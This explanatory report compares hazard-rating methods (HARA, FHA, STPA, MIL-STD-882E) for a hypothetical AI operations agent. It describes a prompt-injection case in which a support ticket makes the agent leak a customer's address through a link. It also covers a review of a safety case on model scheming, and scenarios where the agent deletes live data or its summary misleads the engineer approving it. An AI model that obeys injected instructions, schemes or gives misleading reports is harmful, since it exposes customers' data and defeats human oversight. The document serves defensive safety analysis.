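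In a similar example, Stein describes how ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated tool, through a browser where the user is logged in, or by running code with the right access token. An analyst who looked only for a tool called "Google Drive" would miss the other two routes.

If the agent has a shell, the company has to use the permissions of the account that runs it to work out which effects are possible. Those effects are finite, and there may be few of them if the account can only read one folder of logs. But an account for repairing production servers normally needs broad access, so nearly every effect on the company's list would be possible through the shell.

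General tools are also popular. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol standard between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools for open environments, such as browsers and whole computers, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of the downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not calls, and Stein could find download figures for only about a fifth of the servers that host these tools. The distinction between narrow and general tools is also uncertain, as human experts agreed with the language model's classification 72% of the time.

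The list of tools can also grow without anyone noticing. Stein found that the share of new tool servers showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% by February 2026. Developers still publish these servers, so an operator can choose whether to connect them. If an agent could write and install its own tools during a task, the operator's list would be out of date as soon as it installed one.

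### What a tool's label can tell an analyst

The official blog of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) describes four labels that a tool's author can attach to the tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, can make destructive changes, is safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. These labels seem to offer a ready-made list of hazards. For instance, a tool that isn't safe to call twice could issue duplicate refunds.

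The labels are optional, however, and the software that runs the agent must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An author can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. If a label is missing, the standard's default is the worst case, so an unlabelled tool that deletes draft emails gets the same description as a command shell. That default is sensible for deciding when to ask a person for approval, but it doesn't rank the two tools by severity. The operator has to check what each tool does and assign the severity.

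### How two harmless tools can leak data

Suppose the operations agent has one tool that looks up customer records and another that opens web pages. The first can't send anything outside the company, and the second has no access to customer data. An analyst who rated each tool separately might find little risk in either.

An attacker then submits a support ticket containing an instruction to look up a certain customer's home address, add it to the end of a link to the attacker's website, and open the link. The agent follows the instruction, and its request for the page delivers the address to the attacker. Both tools have only read something, so a "read-only" label would have been accurate for each.

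Software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Attackers can exploit this combination because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. According to Model Context Protocol, researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. Private data can also leak without an attacker. The calendar agent in the STPA study disclosed a medical appointment while trying to be helpful.

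Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is much quicker for the analyst to ask whether each tool can read private data, whether it can bring in untrusted content, and whether it can send anything out, which takes 30 answers for ten tools. The analyst then checks whether the agent as a whole has all three abilities. This shortcut only finds data leaks that depend on those abilities. It wouldn't find, for example, that a refund tool and an account-closing tool can together leave a customer unable to receive money the company owes them.

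Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so the company should rate effects for the deployed agent rather than for each tool in isolation. It must also repeat the analysis whenever someone adds a tool. A web browser might be harmless in an agent that handles only public documents, but not in one that can read customer records.

### Building hazards from the words of an instruction

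The list of tools shows the worst an agent could do, but not which ordinary requests are likely to go wrong. Analysts need to know that to design tests or write requirements. Chen and colleagues addressed this problem for household robots with ARGOS, a system that replaces the list of functions with a list of attributes that make people, objects, places and tasks dangerous.

ARGOS starts with an instruction in a setting, such as "deliver hot soup while a child is playing". A language parser picks out the important elements, here the child and the delivery. ARGOS then searches a set of rules written by experts for entries close enough in meaning to these elements. The entry for a child specifies a height of 80 to 120 cm, hands less than 6 cm wide, and the ability to accelerate sideways very suddenly. The entry for a delivery requires the robot to reach the recipient precisely and let go at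 the right moment.

A language model must then describe an accident that these attributes cause together. For pairs, the prompt requires an accident that would be impossible if either factor were removed. In the soup example, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The stop causes the injury here, although a list of functions might have included "stop for obstacles" as a safety measure.

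Finally, ARGOS derives a safety requirement from the accident, using the robot's specifications and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. In the soup example, the requirement limits how hard the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 seed scenarios, which ARGOS expanded into 365 hazard scenarios, about eight for each seed. The rules make this expansion easy. The 22 sample entries printed in the paper give 1,793 combinations when taken one, two or three at a time, although many would be irrelevant to a given instruction.

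The evaluation compared ARGOS with two simpler methods that used the same language model. The plain version gave the model only the scenario and the robot's capabilities. The step-by-step version also told it to identify vulnerabilities, simulate the robot's actions and predict the consequences. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the results from 1 to 10. Three human reviewers with backgrounds in safety-critical systems also scored the results for a sample of 108 scenarios, without knowing which method had produced each result. The table gives that sample's scores for finding rare or hidden hazards.

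| Method | Score from the language model | Score from the human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

Human judges and the language model both scored ARGOS highest, but the language model gave it a much larger lead over the plain version. The human scores differ by 0.83 points, which could be due to chance, given roughly 36 scenarios per method and scores that varied by more than two points. The lead over the step-by-step version is more convincing.

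The human reviewers and the language model also disagreed about which of the simpler methods was better. The step-by-step version produced orderly but repetitive accounts, and in one case involving hot water it described the risk of slipping six times. The reviewers called this kind of output "correct nonsense", while the language model rated it slightly above the plain version. Chen and colleagues also report that the language model's scores were generally about 1.5 points too high. This is a serious weakness in a judge of hazard analyses, because a long list of similar hazards can look thorough.

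Only a language model judged the finished safety requirements. Their average score was 7.97, compared with 7.38 for the plain version. Most of the gain came from the attributes, since adding the ISO standard without them lowered the score to 7.28. None of these scores measures how many real hazards ARGOS missed. Measuring that would require a reference list of hazards or a record of accidents, and nobody has either for open-ended household robots.

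ARGOS also needs a finite list, because experts have to write the attributes and the system can't retrieve one they left out. But attributes are easier to reuse than functions, because the entry for a child applies to every task near a child. A similar list for the operations agent might describe a record as private or irreplaceable, a recipient as outside the company, and a payment as already made. Nobody has tested ARGOS on this kind of agent, and its output would still need a rating, because it produces requirements without scores for severity, exposure or controllability.

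### The case for an operational design domain

Another approach is to rate the agent only on instructions that fall within its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions and uses for which it is designed. If a self-driving car's domain is highways in clear weather, its safety assessment doesn't apply to city streets or snow.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models need the same kind of limit. The harm from an error depends on the application, and these models have so many applications that assessing all their risks is intractable. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Developers and auditors should therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately.

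The proposed method describes each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability), and the assets at stake. Analysts check the combinations for hazards. In one example, the application is human health, the weak point is the training data, and the characteristic is race. The hazard is that a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data didn't represent them properly. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B (critical and probable) on the index from the Codex study.

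The argument is strongest on severity, because an analyst can't judge severity without knowing what the system is for. It doesn't resolve how to assess likelihood, which Khlaaf puts outside the paper's scope. The application headings are also too broad to define a boundary on their own. For example, "Productivity and Education" could include almost everything an office agent does.

A useful domain needs limits that someone can check. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, treats every safety guarantee as void once the system leaves its domain. The domain also covers what the system is allowed to do. For instance, hospital policy could forbid a robot from crossing a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to cross it.

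For the company's refunds, the domain could be orders from the past 90 days, in one currency, for no more than $200. The tool gateway can check all three conditions. "Reasonable customer service requests" would be a poor domain, because another language model or a person would have to decide what was reasonable. Even with the first domain, a refund can meet all three conditions and still go to someone who isn't owed it.

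Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found indirect support for Khlaaf when they reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. Of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, five gave the agent general rules that someone could verify from its actions. For example, one rule forbids an airline agent from helping with a booking once the customer has flown any part of it. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. If the five had been distributed at random among the 80, the chance that all of them would be in the narrow group is about 0.2%. But the other 20 narrow benchmarks had no such rules either, so a narrow domain makes the rules easier to write but doesn't ensure that anyone writes them.

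Even a finite domain can produce a long list of requirements. Hong and colleagues applied an automated version of STPA to an assistant that handles medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a 4% sample to keep the work manageable.

### What a narrow domain costs

One objection is that people use agents because agents can handle tasks nobody planned for. If the company has to foresee and assess every use, it might as well write ordinary software for each one. The demand for general tools in Stein's data suggests that many developers would not want to give up this flexibility.

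Hong and colleagues offer a partial answer. They tested software checks on three narrow agents: a customer service agent, an in-car voice assistant and the medical records assistant. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. The software checks eliminated a large class of these violations. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked agent gets immediate feedback on its mistake and can try something else.

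This is good evidence that limits *within* a domain can have little effect on an agent's performance. It doesn't show that confining the agent to the domain has little effect, because the benchmarks contained only tasks from that domain and so couldn't measure the loss of other abilities.

Some checks would also make an agent less useful within its domain. About a quarter of the requirements that Hong and colleagues examined were probably impossible to enforce with ordinary software. One was that the agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. They suggest that developers could instead use a stricter rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back".

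Many operators already accept some limits. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents set tight limits, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A limit on steps doesn't define a domain, though, because a single step can delete a database.

How much usefulness the company would lose depends on the function. Refunds are repetitive, so a narrow domain would probably cover nearly all of them, and staff could handle the rest. For the production servers, the company could replace the shell with separate tools for reading logs, checking disk space and restarting a service. Analysts could then list what the agent can do and rate the effects. But a serious outage may need a command that nobody put on the list. The company would then need an engineer to use the shell, and would lose the agent's help when it might be most valuable.

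## What levels do the three methods give the same agent?

Suppose the company keeps the shell because it wants the agent's help in an outage, and rates all five functions as they stand. The agent does 10,000 tasks a month: 8,000 ticket summaries (80%), 1,400 emails (14%), 500 refunds (5%), 90 record edits (0.9%) and 10 commands on the production servers (0.1%). These figures and the ratings that follow are invented for illustration. A real company would take the counts from its tool gateway's log and have to justify each rating.

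HARA covers only injuries, so a strict HARA would rate all five functions QM. To get results worth comparing, the company borrows the impact ratings from car cybersecurity and treats moderate as S1, major as S2 and severe as S3. This departs far from ISO 26262, and the resulting ASILs would mean nothing to a car maker. For the FHA, moderate becomes minor, major stays major, and severe becomes hazardous or catastrophic.

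| Agent function | Worst credible effect | S and C | ASIL by share of time | ASIL by frequency | FHA class and DAL | One constraint from STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise support tickets | Many summaries leave out the complaint | S1, C2 | A (E4) | A (E4) | Minor, D | A summary must include every request the customer makes |
| Email customers | Thousands of customers' details go to strangers | S2, C3 | C (E4) | C (E4) | Major, C | An email must not contain another customer's data |
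| Issue refunds | Repeated refunds cost $200,000 | S2, C2 | A (E3) | B (E4) | Major, C | The agent must not pay the same refund twice |
| Edit customer records | The agent overwrites 20,000 correct addresses | S2, C2 | QM (E2) | B (E4) | Major, C | An edit must match a request from that customer |
| Run commands on production servers | The agent deletes the customer database, and no backup is usable | S3, C3 | B (E2) | C (E3) | Catastrophic, A | The agent must not delete live data |

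Oddly, the time-based HARA gives emails a stricter level than the commands that could destroy the database, and ticket summaries a stricter level than record edits. FHA gives the production commands the strictest level and the summaries the least strict.

### Ten commands among 10,000 tasks

In the hazardous event for the production commands, an engineer asks the agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes the live database. Rebuilding the records brings the cost to just over $1 million, which is severe (S3). The deletion takes seconds and nobody reviews the command first, so the event is C3. The analysts give no credit for the tool gateway because it is part of the agent.

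HARA can be used for systems that operate without a human supervisor. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to an unsupervised vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

The remaining factor, exposure, depends on how the analysts measure it. If all tasks take about the same time, the commands take up 0.1% of operating time. This is under 1%, so the class is E2, the sum is 8 and the level is ASIL B. If the analysts count occasions instead, ten a month is E3, the class for situations that arise at least once a month but not on almost every drive, where the company treats a day of the agent's operation as a drive. The sum is then 9 and the level is ASIL C.

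Frequency seems the better measure here, and ASIL C the better answer, because a wrong command can only happen when the agent issues a command. The number of commands therefore matters more than the minutes they take. The usual advice is to use the share of time for faults that do harm at once, as a deletion does, but that advice suits faults that can happen at any moment. For example, the chance that a headlight goes out at night depends on how many hours the car spends driving at night.

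Another problem with the share of time is that tasks rarely take equally long. If each production command takes ten minutes and every other task takes ten seconds, the commands take up 5.7% of operating time. That is E3, so the level is ASIL C by either measure.

The other problem is that the commands' share falls when the agent gets more harmless work. HARA's guidance gives no percentage for E1, but with tenfold steps between classes, E1 would cover shares below 0.1%. If the company raises ticket summaries from 8,000 to 18,000, the commands' share drops to 0.05%. The commands would then be rated E1 and ASIL A, although the agent still runs ten of them a month on the same database.

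Exposure also differs between operators. In Electronic Design, Hobbs and Lee point out that the probability of meeting black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba. If a software firm's agent runs 500 production commands a month, its exposure by frequency would be E4, and the same deletion would be ASIL D.

### Adding a person who approves each command

Now suppose that an engineer has to approve every production command. The controllability class depends on how many destructive commands the engineer would stop.

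| Destructive commands stopped | Class | ASIL by share of time | ASIL by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody checks | C3 | B | C |
| At least 90% | C2 | A | B |
| At least 99% | C1 | QM | A |

With C1 and the time-based exposure, the sum is 6, so the function that can delete the database needs only ordinary quality management. This result is hard to defend because it depends on the weaker measure of exposure and on a 99% success rate that the company probably hasn't measured. Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent confirmation requests, although ten a month is not very frequent.

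When aircraft manufacturers can't validate an important assumption, the FAA wants them either to build in extra caution or to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The company couldn't show that for its HARA, because changing two uncertain choices moves the result from QM to ASIL C.

### The same deletion in an FHA

In an FHA, it makes no difference that the commands are only 0.1% of the agent's tasks, because only the worst credible effect counts.

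The analysts have to decide what "catastrophic" means for a company. The FAA normally calls a failure catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A reasonable business equivalent is a loss that would close the company, so the classification depends on the company's finances rather than on the agent. If the company couldn't survive losing its database, the deletion is catastrophic and the function needs DAL A. If it could reopen and absorb the $1 million, the deletion is hazardous and the function needs DAL B.

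The table assumes that losing the database would close the company. The FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so one wrong command must not be enough to lose the database. The company would therefore need another barrier, such as a backup that the agent can't reach. The FAA also expects a detailed safety analysis for most hazardous and catastrophic conditions. For minor ones, an FHA and a check that the function is independent of the others are usually enough. A company using an FHA would therefore put most of its effort into ten tasks a month.

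Suppose one in 10,000 production commands destroys the database. At ten commands a month, this would happen about once in 83 years. By the FAA's rule for failures that matter in only one flight phase, the company should use this rate per production command rather than the average over all the agent's tasks, which is one in 10 million, a thousand times lower.

An approver could lower the class of some failures, as a flight crew can, but analysts also have to consider what happens if the crew acts too late or not at all. The engineer would probably notice a command that names the customer database, but might miss one that deletes a storage volume with a meaningless name. That deletion would still be catastrophic, so the function stays at DAL A, as the aircraft brakes did.

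### An approver who sees only the agent's summary

In the STPA, the losses are destroyed data and an outage, and the control structure runs from the engineer through the agent and the tool gateway to the servers. For the agent's commands, the four types of unsafe control action produce more than the deletion:

- The agent doesn't restart a service that has crashed.
- It deletes a volume that holds live data.
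- It starts moving the database to a new server before the backup has finished.
- It stops the move halfway and leaves the records split between two servers.

The engineer's approval is a control action too, and it is unsafe if the command would delete live data. In one loss scenario, the agent has wrongly recorded the volume as unused, and the engineer sees only the agent's summary, "remove unused storage". The summary repeats the mistake, so the engineer can read it carefully and still approve the deletion.

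Leveson and Thomas list correct but misleading feedback among the causes of unsafe control actions. For example, when an aircraft's wheels lock, a sensor correctly reports a wheel speed of zero even though the aircraft is still moving. Similarly, the summary could accurately describe what the agent is trying to do without showing what the command will delete.

The approval screen must therefore show the exact command and the data it would affect, and this information must come from the gateway or the servers rather than the agent. Until it does, the company has little reason to rate the engineer C1.

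In other scenarios, the decision is correct but the system carries it out wrongly. The agent might change the command after the engineer approves it, or the gateway might run a command that nobody approved. The company can require the gateway to run only the exact text the engineer approved. Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for what must happen after a hazard occurs. For this agent, one would require the company to detect a deletion and restore the data within a set time.

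*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a similar system, an AI tool that performs hazard analyses. The tool's controllers include a language model, software that validates the output, an export gate and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that someone receives a report by email before its validation errors are resolved. The company's gateway would have a similar flaw if it logged a warning about a dangerous command but still ran the command. The analysis produced 29 principles for the tool, each linked to the specific code that enforces it.

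### Why the results differ

| | HARA | FHA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is rare | Can lower the level | Doesn't change the level | Doesn't remove the unsafe action |
| A person might prevent the harm | Lowers the level in steps, at 90% and 99% | Can lower a failure's class if people can recognise it and respond in time | Earns no credit; analysts look for ways the person could go wrong |
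| Most severe outcome | One death is enough | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | No fixed scale; stakeholders can rank the losses |
| Result | An ASIL for each safety goal | A DAL for each function | Constraints and loss scenarios |

Exposure causes the largest disagreement between HARA and FHA. If the analysts rated all five functions E4, as if the dangerous situation were always common, the production commands would rise from ASIL B to D. Emails would stay at C, refunds and record edits would become B, and summaries would stay at A. This order is close to the FHA's, except that emails rank above refunds and record edits.

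That remaining difference comes from credit for human intervention, since staff can often stop a run of wrong refunds but cannot recall an email. If the analysts also rate every function C3, refunds and record edits rise to ASIL C and summaries to ASIL B. The two methods then rank the functions in the same order, because only severity still varies between functions in the HARA.

Even so, ASIL D and DAL A don't mean the same thing, because the top severity classes differ. S3 includes both a crash that would probably kill one person and one that would kill ten. In an FHA, a single death can be classified as hazardous, while ten deaths are catastrophic. On the company's adapted scale, S3 includes every loss of $1 million or more, whether or not the company would survive it. An event rated S3 could therefore need either DAL B or DAL A.

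The last disagreement arises because the methods' outputs take different forms. STPA's constraint on the approval screen would be just as necessary at QM as at ASIL D. A level helps the company decide how thoroughly to test the screen, but not what it must show.

### Whether to count exposure and human intervention

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for NHTSA, gives some support for relying on severity alone. It compared six standards, including ISO 26262 and the aircraft software standard DO-178C, and concluded that severity alone can serve as the measure of risk for software, as in DO-178C. It also suggested that experiments could provide better data for exposure and controllability ratings.

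The company's exposure data may be better than a car maker's, because the gateway can log every task, while a car maker has to estimate how people drive. But the log only covers past work, and a single new project could triple the number of production commands. Controllability is a bigger problem. Unless the company tests its approvers with dangerous commands, it won't know whether they stop 90% or 99% of such commands.

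The FHA result is therefore the safer choice for production commands. Doshi and colleagues make a related argument about customer data and medical records, where even unlikely harm may be unacceptable.

Ignoring exposure also makes it harder to set priorities. The FHA gives emails, refunds and record edits the same DAL, although the agent sends more than 15 emails for every record it edits. If the chance of a serious mistake per task is similar, emails will cause far more of them, but the DALs alone would give a company no reason to work on emails first.

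### Using the methods in sequence

The three methods work better together than as alternative ways to assign a level. STPA is best for finding dangerous cases and writing rules to prevent them. FHA is best for setting the level of functions that could do ruinous harm, however rarely the agent uses them. HARA is best for comparing functions of similar severity when the company has reliable task counts and has tested its approvers. It also shows how much an approver would have to catch to justify a lower level.

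Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) combined HARA with STPA in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA. They identified unsafe control actions, then rated the hazards, and then used STPA to look for the causes of the unsafe actions. This order is efficient because the analysts already know which hazards are most serious when they begin the detailed search for causes. The study produced 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

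The company could add an FHA to this sequence:

1. Use STPA to list the losses, draw the control structure and find the unsafe control actions.
2. Use FHA to classify the worst credible effect of each action and set a level for each function.
3. Use HARA, with exposure by frequency, to decide which functions at the same level to work on first. In the example, emails (ASIL C) would come before refunds and record edits (both B).
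4. Return to STPA to find the causes and write the constraints, then test each constraint as thoroughly as the function's DAL requires.

The company should decide before it starts that the FHA sets the level. Otherwise it could run both methods and keep the cheaper result. If it can't enforce the constraints on a function, it may have to take that function away from the agent. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

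The FAA expects manufacturers to update an FHA as the design develops, and the company's results could change too. Suppose the company starts keeping backups that the agent can't reach, and staff show that they can restore the database in four hours. The worst credible effect of a deletion would then be a $20,000 outage, which is minor, so the function could drop from DAL A to DAL D. But the company would depend on the backups to prevent a catastrophic loss, so it would have to build and test them to DAL A.

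## Can an agent with tasks of differing severity carry a single level?

The functional hazard assessment gave the operations agent DAL A for production commands and DAL D for ticket summaries. If a customer or an insurer asks for one level for the whole agent, the company needs a rule for choosing it. The company could use the level of the worst function, use the level of the typical task, or first remove the most dangerous permissions and then rate what remains.

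### The worst function governs

The simplest rule is to give the agent the highest level any of its functions needs, which is DAL A. IEC applies this rule to functions that share a safety system without sufficient independence.

The rule is safe because it doesn't rely on the functions being separate. If a wrong summary leads the agent to delete live storage, the company has already built the summariser to the level that the deletion requires. Adding harmless tasks to the agent's work also can't lower the level.

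The drawback is that the company uses money and engineers' time on functions that don't need DAL A. If 1% of the 8,000 monthly summaries go wrong at $5 each, the errors cost $400 a month, so eliminating them would save only $4,800 a year. That wouldn't pay for much of the analysis and testing that DAL A requires. If the company has 500 hours of engineers' time and divides them equally among the five functions, the production commands get only 100. Some of the work on the other functions isn't wasted, though, because the company has to examine the shared model, memory and tool gateway for the commands anyway.

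A less obvious problem is that the level can't rise above DAL A. If the company gave an agent already at DAL A a second ruinous function, such as moving money between the company's bank accounts, the agent's level would stay the same.

### The typical task governs

Basing the agent's level on its typical task fails, as the next table shows. Four out of five tasks are summaries, so this rule would put the agent at DAL D. The table assumes that losing the database closes the company and costs $5 million in total.

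| | Ticket summaries | Production commands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 8,000 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of one failure | $5 | $5 million |
| Expected failures a month | 80 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss a month | $400 | $50,000 |

The commands fail a tenth as often as the summaries, but their expected loss is 125 times as large. To reduce it to $400, the same as for the summaries, the company would have to cut the commands' failure rate to 8 in a million, which is 1/1,250 of the summaries' rate.

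The company might not notice the problem from its own statistics. Across both functions, 1.0% of tasks fail. If every production command failed, the figure would rise only to 1.1%. At the assumed failure rate, there is an 89% chance that a year passes without a bad command, so the company would probably see only bad summaries.

Using the average loss is better than using the typical task, because the average includes losses from the commands. But the average is only $6.29 per task, which is close to the $5 cost of a bad summary. A failed command costs $5 million, and the company can't survive a loss that large.

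### The permitted scope governs

The company can also lower the agent's level by removing the permission that allows the most severe effect. It then rates the agent on the most severe effect that is still possible.

| What the agent may still do | Tasks given up | Worst remaining effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five functions | None | It deletes the customer database | DAL A |
| Everything except production commands | 0.1% | It sends thousands of customers' details to strangers | DAL C |
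| Only summarise tickets | 20% | Many summaries leave out the complaint | DAL D |

In the first step, the company gives up ten tasks a month and lowers the agent two levels, from DAL A to DAL C. The second step removes 1,990 more tasks and lowers the agent by only one level, so most companies would probably stop after the first.

The company is still applying the worst-function rule, but to an agent with fewer functions. This works only if the agent can no longer reach the servers. Instructing it not to use the shell isn't enough, and neither is disconnecting the shell if the agent has another way to reach them.

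Removing the permission also means that engineers have to run the ten commands themselves, and they can delete a database too. During a serious outage, someone will be tempted to restore the agent's shell access for an hour. The agent is at DAL A again for that hour, even if the company's records still show a lower level, so the company should decide in advance who may restore the permission and what has to be in place first.

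### Rating a model that works inside Google

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it were both aware of its own situation and as stealthy as a top human. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have the necessary abilities.

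*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people outside Google DeepMind, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The company hadn't published an analysis of how rigorous the argument needed to be, so the reviewers made their own, using HARA's three factors.

To rate severity, the reviewers first had to define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had described it elsewhere as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set the threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. They found several ways the model might cause such harm, including disrupting Google's services worldwide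 and disabling the safety mechanisms of other AI systems, and gave severity the highest rating.

Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, which the safety case didn't specify. Google has about 185,000 employees, and a model they all used could affect Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers considered exposure substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model. They called controllability uncertain because scheming is covert by definition and because people who review a model's work may trust it too much, tire of alerts or be manipulated by it.

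They concluded that the three factors together indicated "high criticality", and that a similar profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the strictest requirements. They didn't assign an ASIL, and their wording is consistent with several. With S3, E4 and C3, the result would be ASIL D. If "substantial" meant E3 and "uncertain" turned out to be C2, it would be ASIL B, although under ISO 26262 analysts should choose the higher class when in doubt.

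Unlike car makers, the reviewers also rated exposure mostly by how many people and systems the model could reach. Reach also makes an incident more severe, so Google's reach raised two of the three ratings, exposure and severity. Counting reach twice probably didn't change the result, since severity was already at the top, but it would matter for a less powerful company.

The reviewers' strongest evidence comes from accidents that did not involve AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. In both cases, the damage was possible without stealth because one accepted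 change went straight into an important system.

The reviewers therefore objected that Google DeepMind had tested mainly the model. In their own description, the deployed system had 11 components, including memory, a tool gateway, safety monitors and human reviewers, but the tests covered only the language model. A model with little ability to act stealthily could still do great damage if an employee gave it more access than it needed, so the rating should cover the whole deployment.

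### If every unrestricted model reaches the top

The reviewers would have reached the same finding whether all of Google used the model or only Google DeepMind did. Presumably any capable model with broad access to an important company would get a similar rating. The level would then no longer distinguish between these systems, so a company with 20 agents at the top level and time to examine only two closely couldn't use it to decide which two.

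Braking on landing is DAL A on any airliner, but DALs are still useful because the same aircraft has many functions at lower levels and engineers know what work DAL A requires. An unrestricted agent, however, has no boundary between its dangerous and harmless functions, and there is no agreed way to meet the top level for a language model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that tests of a black-box model's behaviour can't by themselves provide enough assurance for a high-criticality decision.

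Assigning the top level to an unrestricted model is mainly a reason to restrict it. Once operators restrict their agents, the agents' levels can differ again. An agent that only answers questions from a folder of public manuals might be DAL D, even if it uses the same model as an agent at DAL A.

### Severity and autonomy in MIL-STD-882E

The US military already considers a system's permissions when it decides how much rigour software needs. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* drops probability from its usual risk matrix for software, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate how likely a software function is to fail. Instead, they combine severity with a "software control category", which describes how much the software can do before a person or another system can intervene.

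The 2012 text classes a loss as catastrophic from $10 million, critical from $1 million, marginal from $100,000, and negligible below that. These figures are meant for costs such as repairs, injuries and environmental cleanup, so applying them to a lost database goes beyond their intended use. On this scale, the company's $5 million loss is critical and a bad summary that costs $5 is negligible. The next table applies the standard to the production commands.

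| What the software may do | Control category | Criticality index for a $5 million loss | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act with no reliable chance for anyone to intervene | 1 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Act, but leave time for independent safeguards to intervene | 2 | 2 | The same without the code analysis |
| Issue commands that someone else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 3 | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
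| Only inform people's decisions | 4 | 4 | Test safety |
| Nothing that affects safety | 5 | 5 | None |

Each reduction in autonomy lowers the required work by one step, but for a catastrophic loss the first two categories both give an index of 1, so having time to intervene does not reduce the work. For a negligible loss, the first four categories all give an index of 4, so the ticket summaries need only safety tests, however much autonomy the agent has in writing them.

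Having an engineer approve each command wouldn't be enough for category 3. The standard also calls for redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition, and an engineer who relies on the agent's own summary isn't independent of the agent.

Under the standard, engineers assign the category and the index to each software function, so each of the five functions gets its own rating. If the company wanted a single index for an agent that runs production commands unsupervised, the worst-function rule would set it at 1.

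That index may be impossible to satisfy. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) studied the problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. Code analysis for an index of 1 includes checking that each condition in a program can affect its outcome. This check reveals little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training. They concluded that completing all the required work would probably be impossible for an AI function that could cause a catastrophe, and that the best option was to lower the function's autonomy or the severity of its failures.

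In their fictional example, robots deliver hazardous packages and use image recognition to find the recipient, and giving a package to the wrong person would be catastrophic. With redundant safeguards, the function could move to category 3 and an index of 2, which doesn't require code analysis. Developers would still have to analyse its design, but the researchers list as an open question what that means for a network that even its developer doesn't fully understand. Lower autonomy therefore narrows the gap between what the standard requires and what anyone can do, but doesn't close it.

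The standard has a sensible procedure for skipped work. If developers omit any of the tasks required for an index of 1, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. The company could adopt a similar procedure, requiring a named executive to accept the risk of the production commands before the agent could run them.

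GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the September 2023 edition as current. The standard had no guidance on AI, according to a talk published the same year by NDIA, a US defence industry association. By 2024, according to NDIA slides, a military working group was considering whether to revise, partly replace or cancel the standard.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system by what it is for. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device. The European Commission describes a second route for systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm, Annex III covers a wide range of business software, especially in human resources, personal insurance and financial risk scoring.

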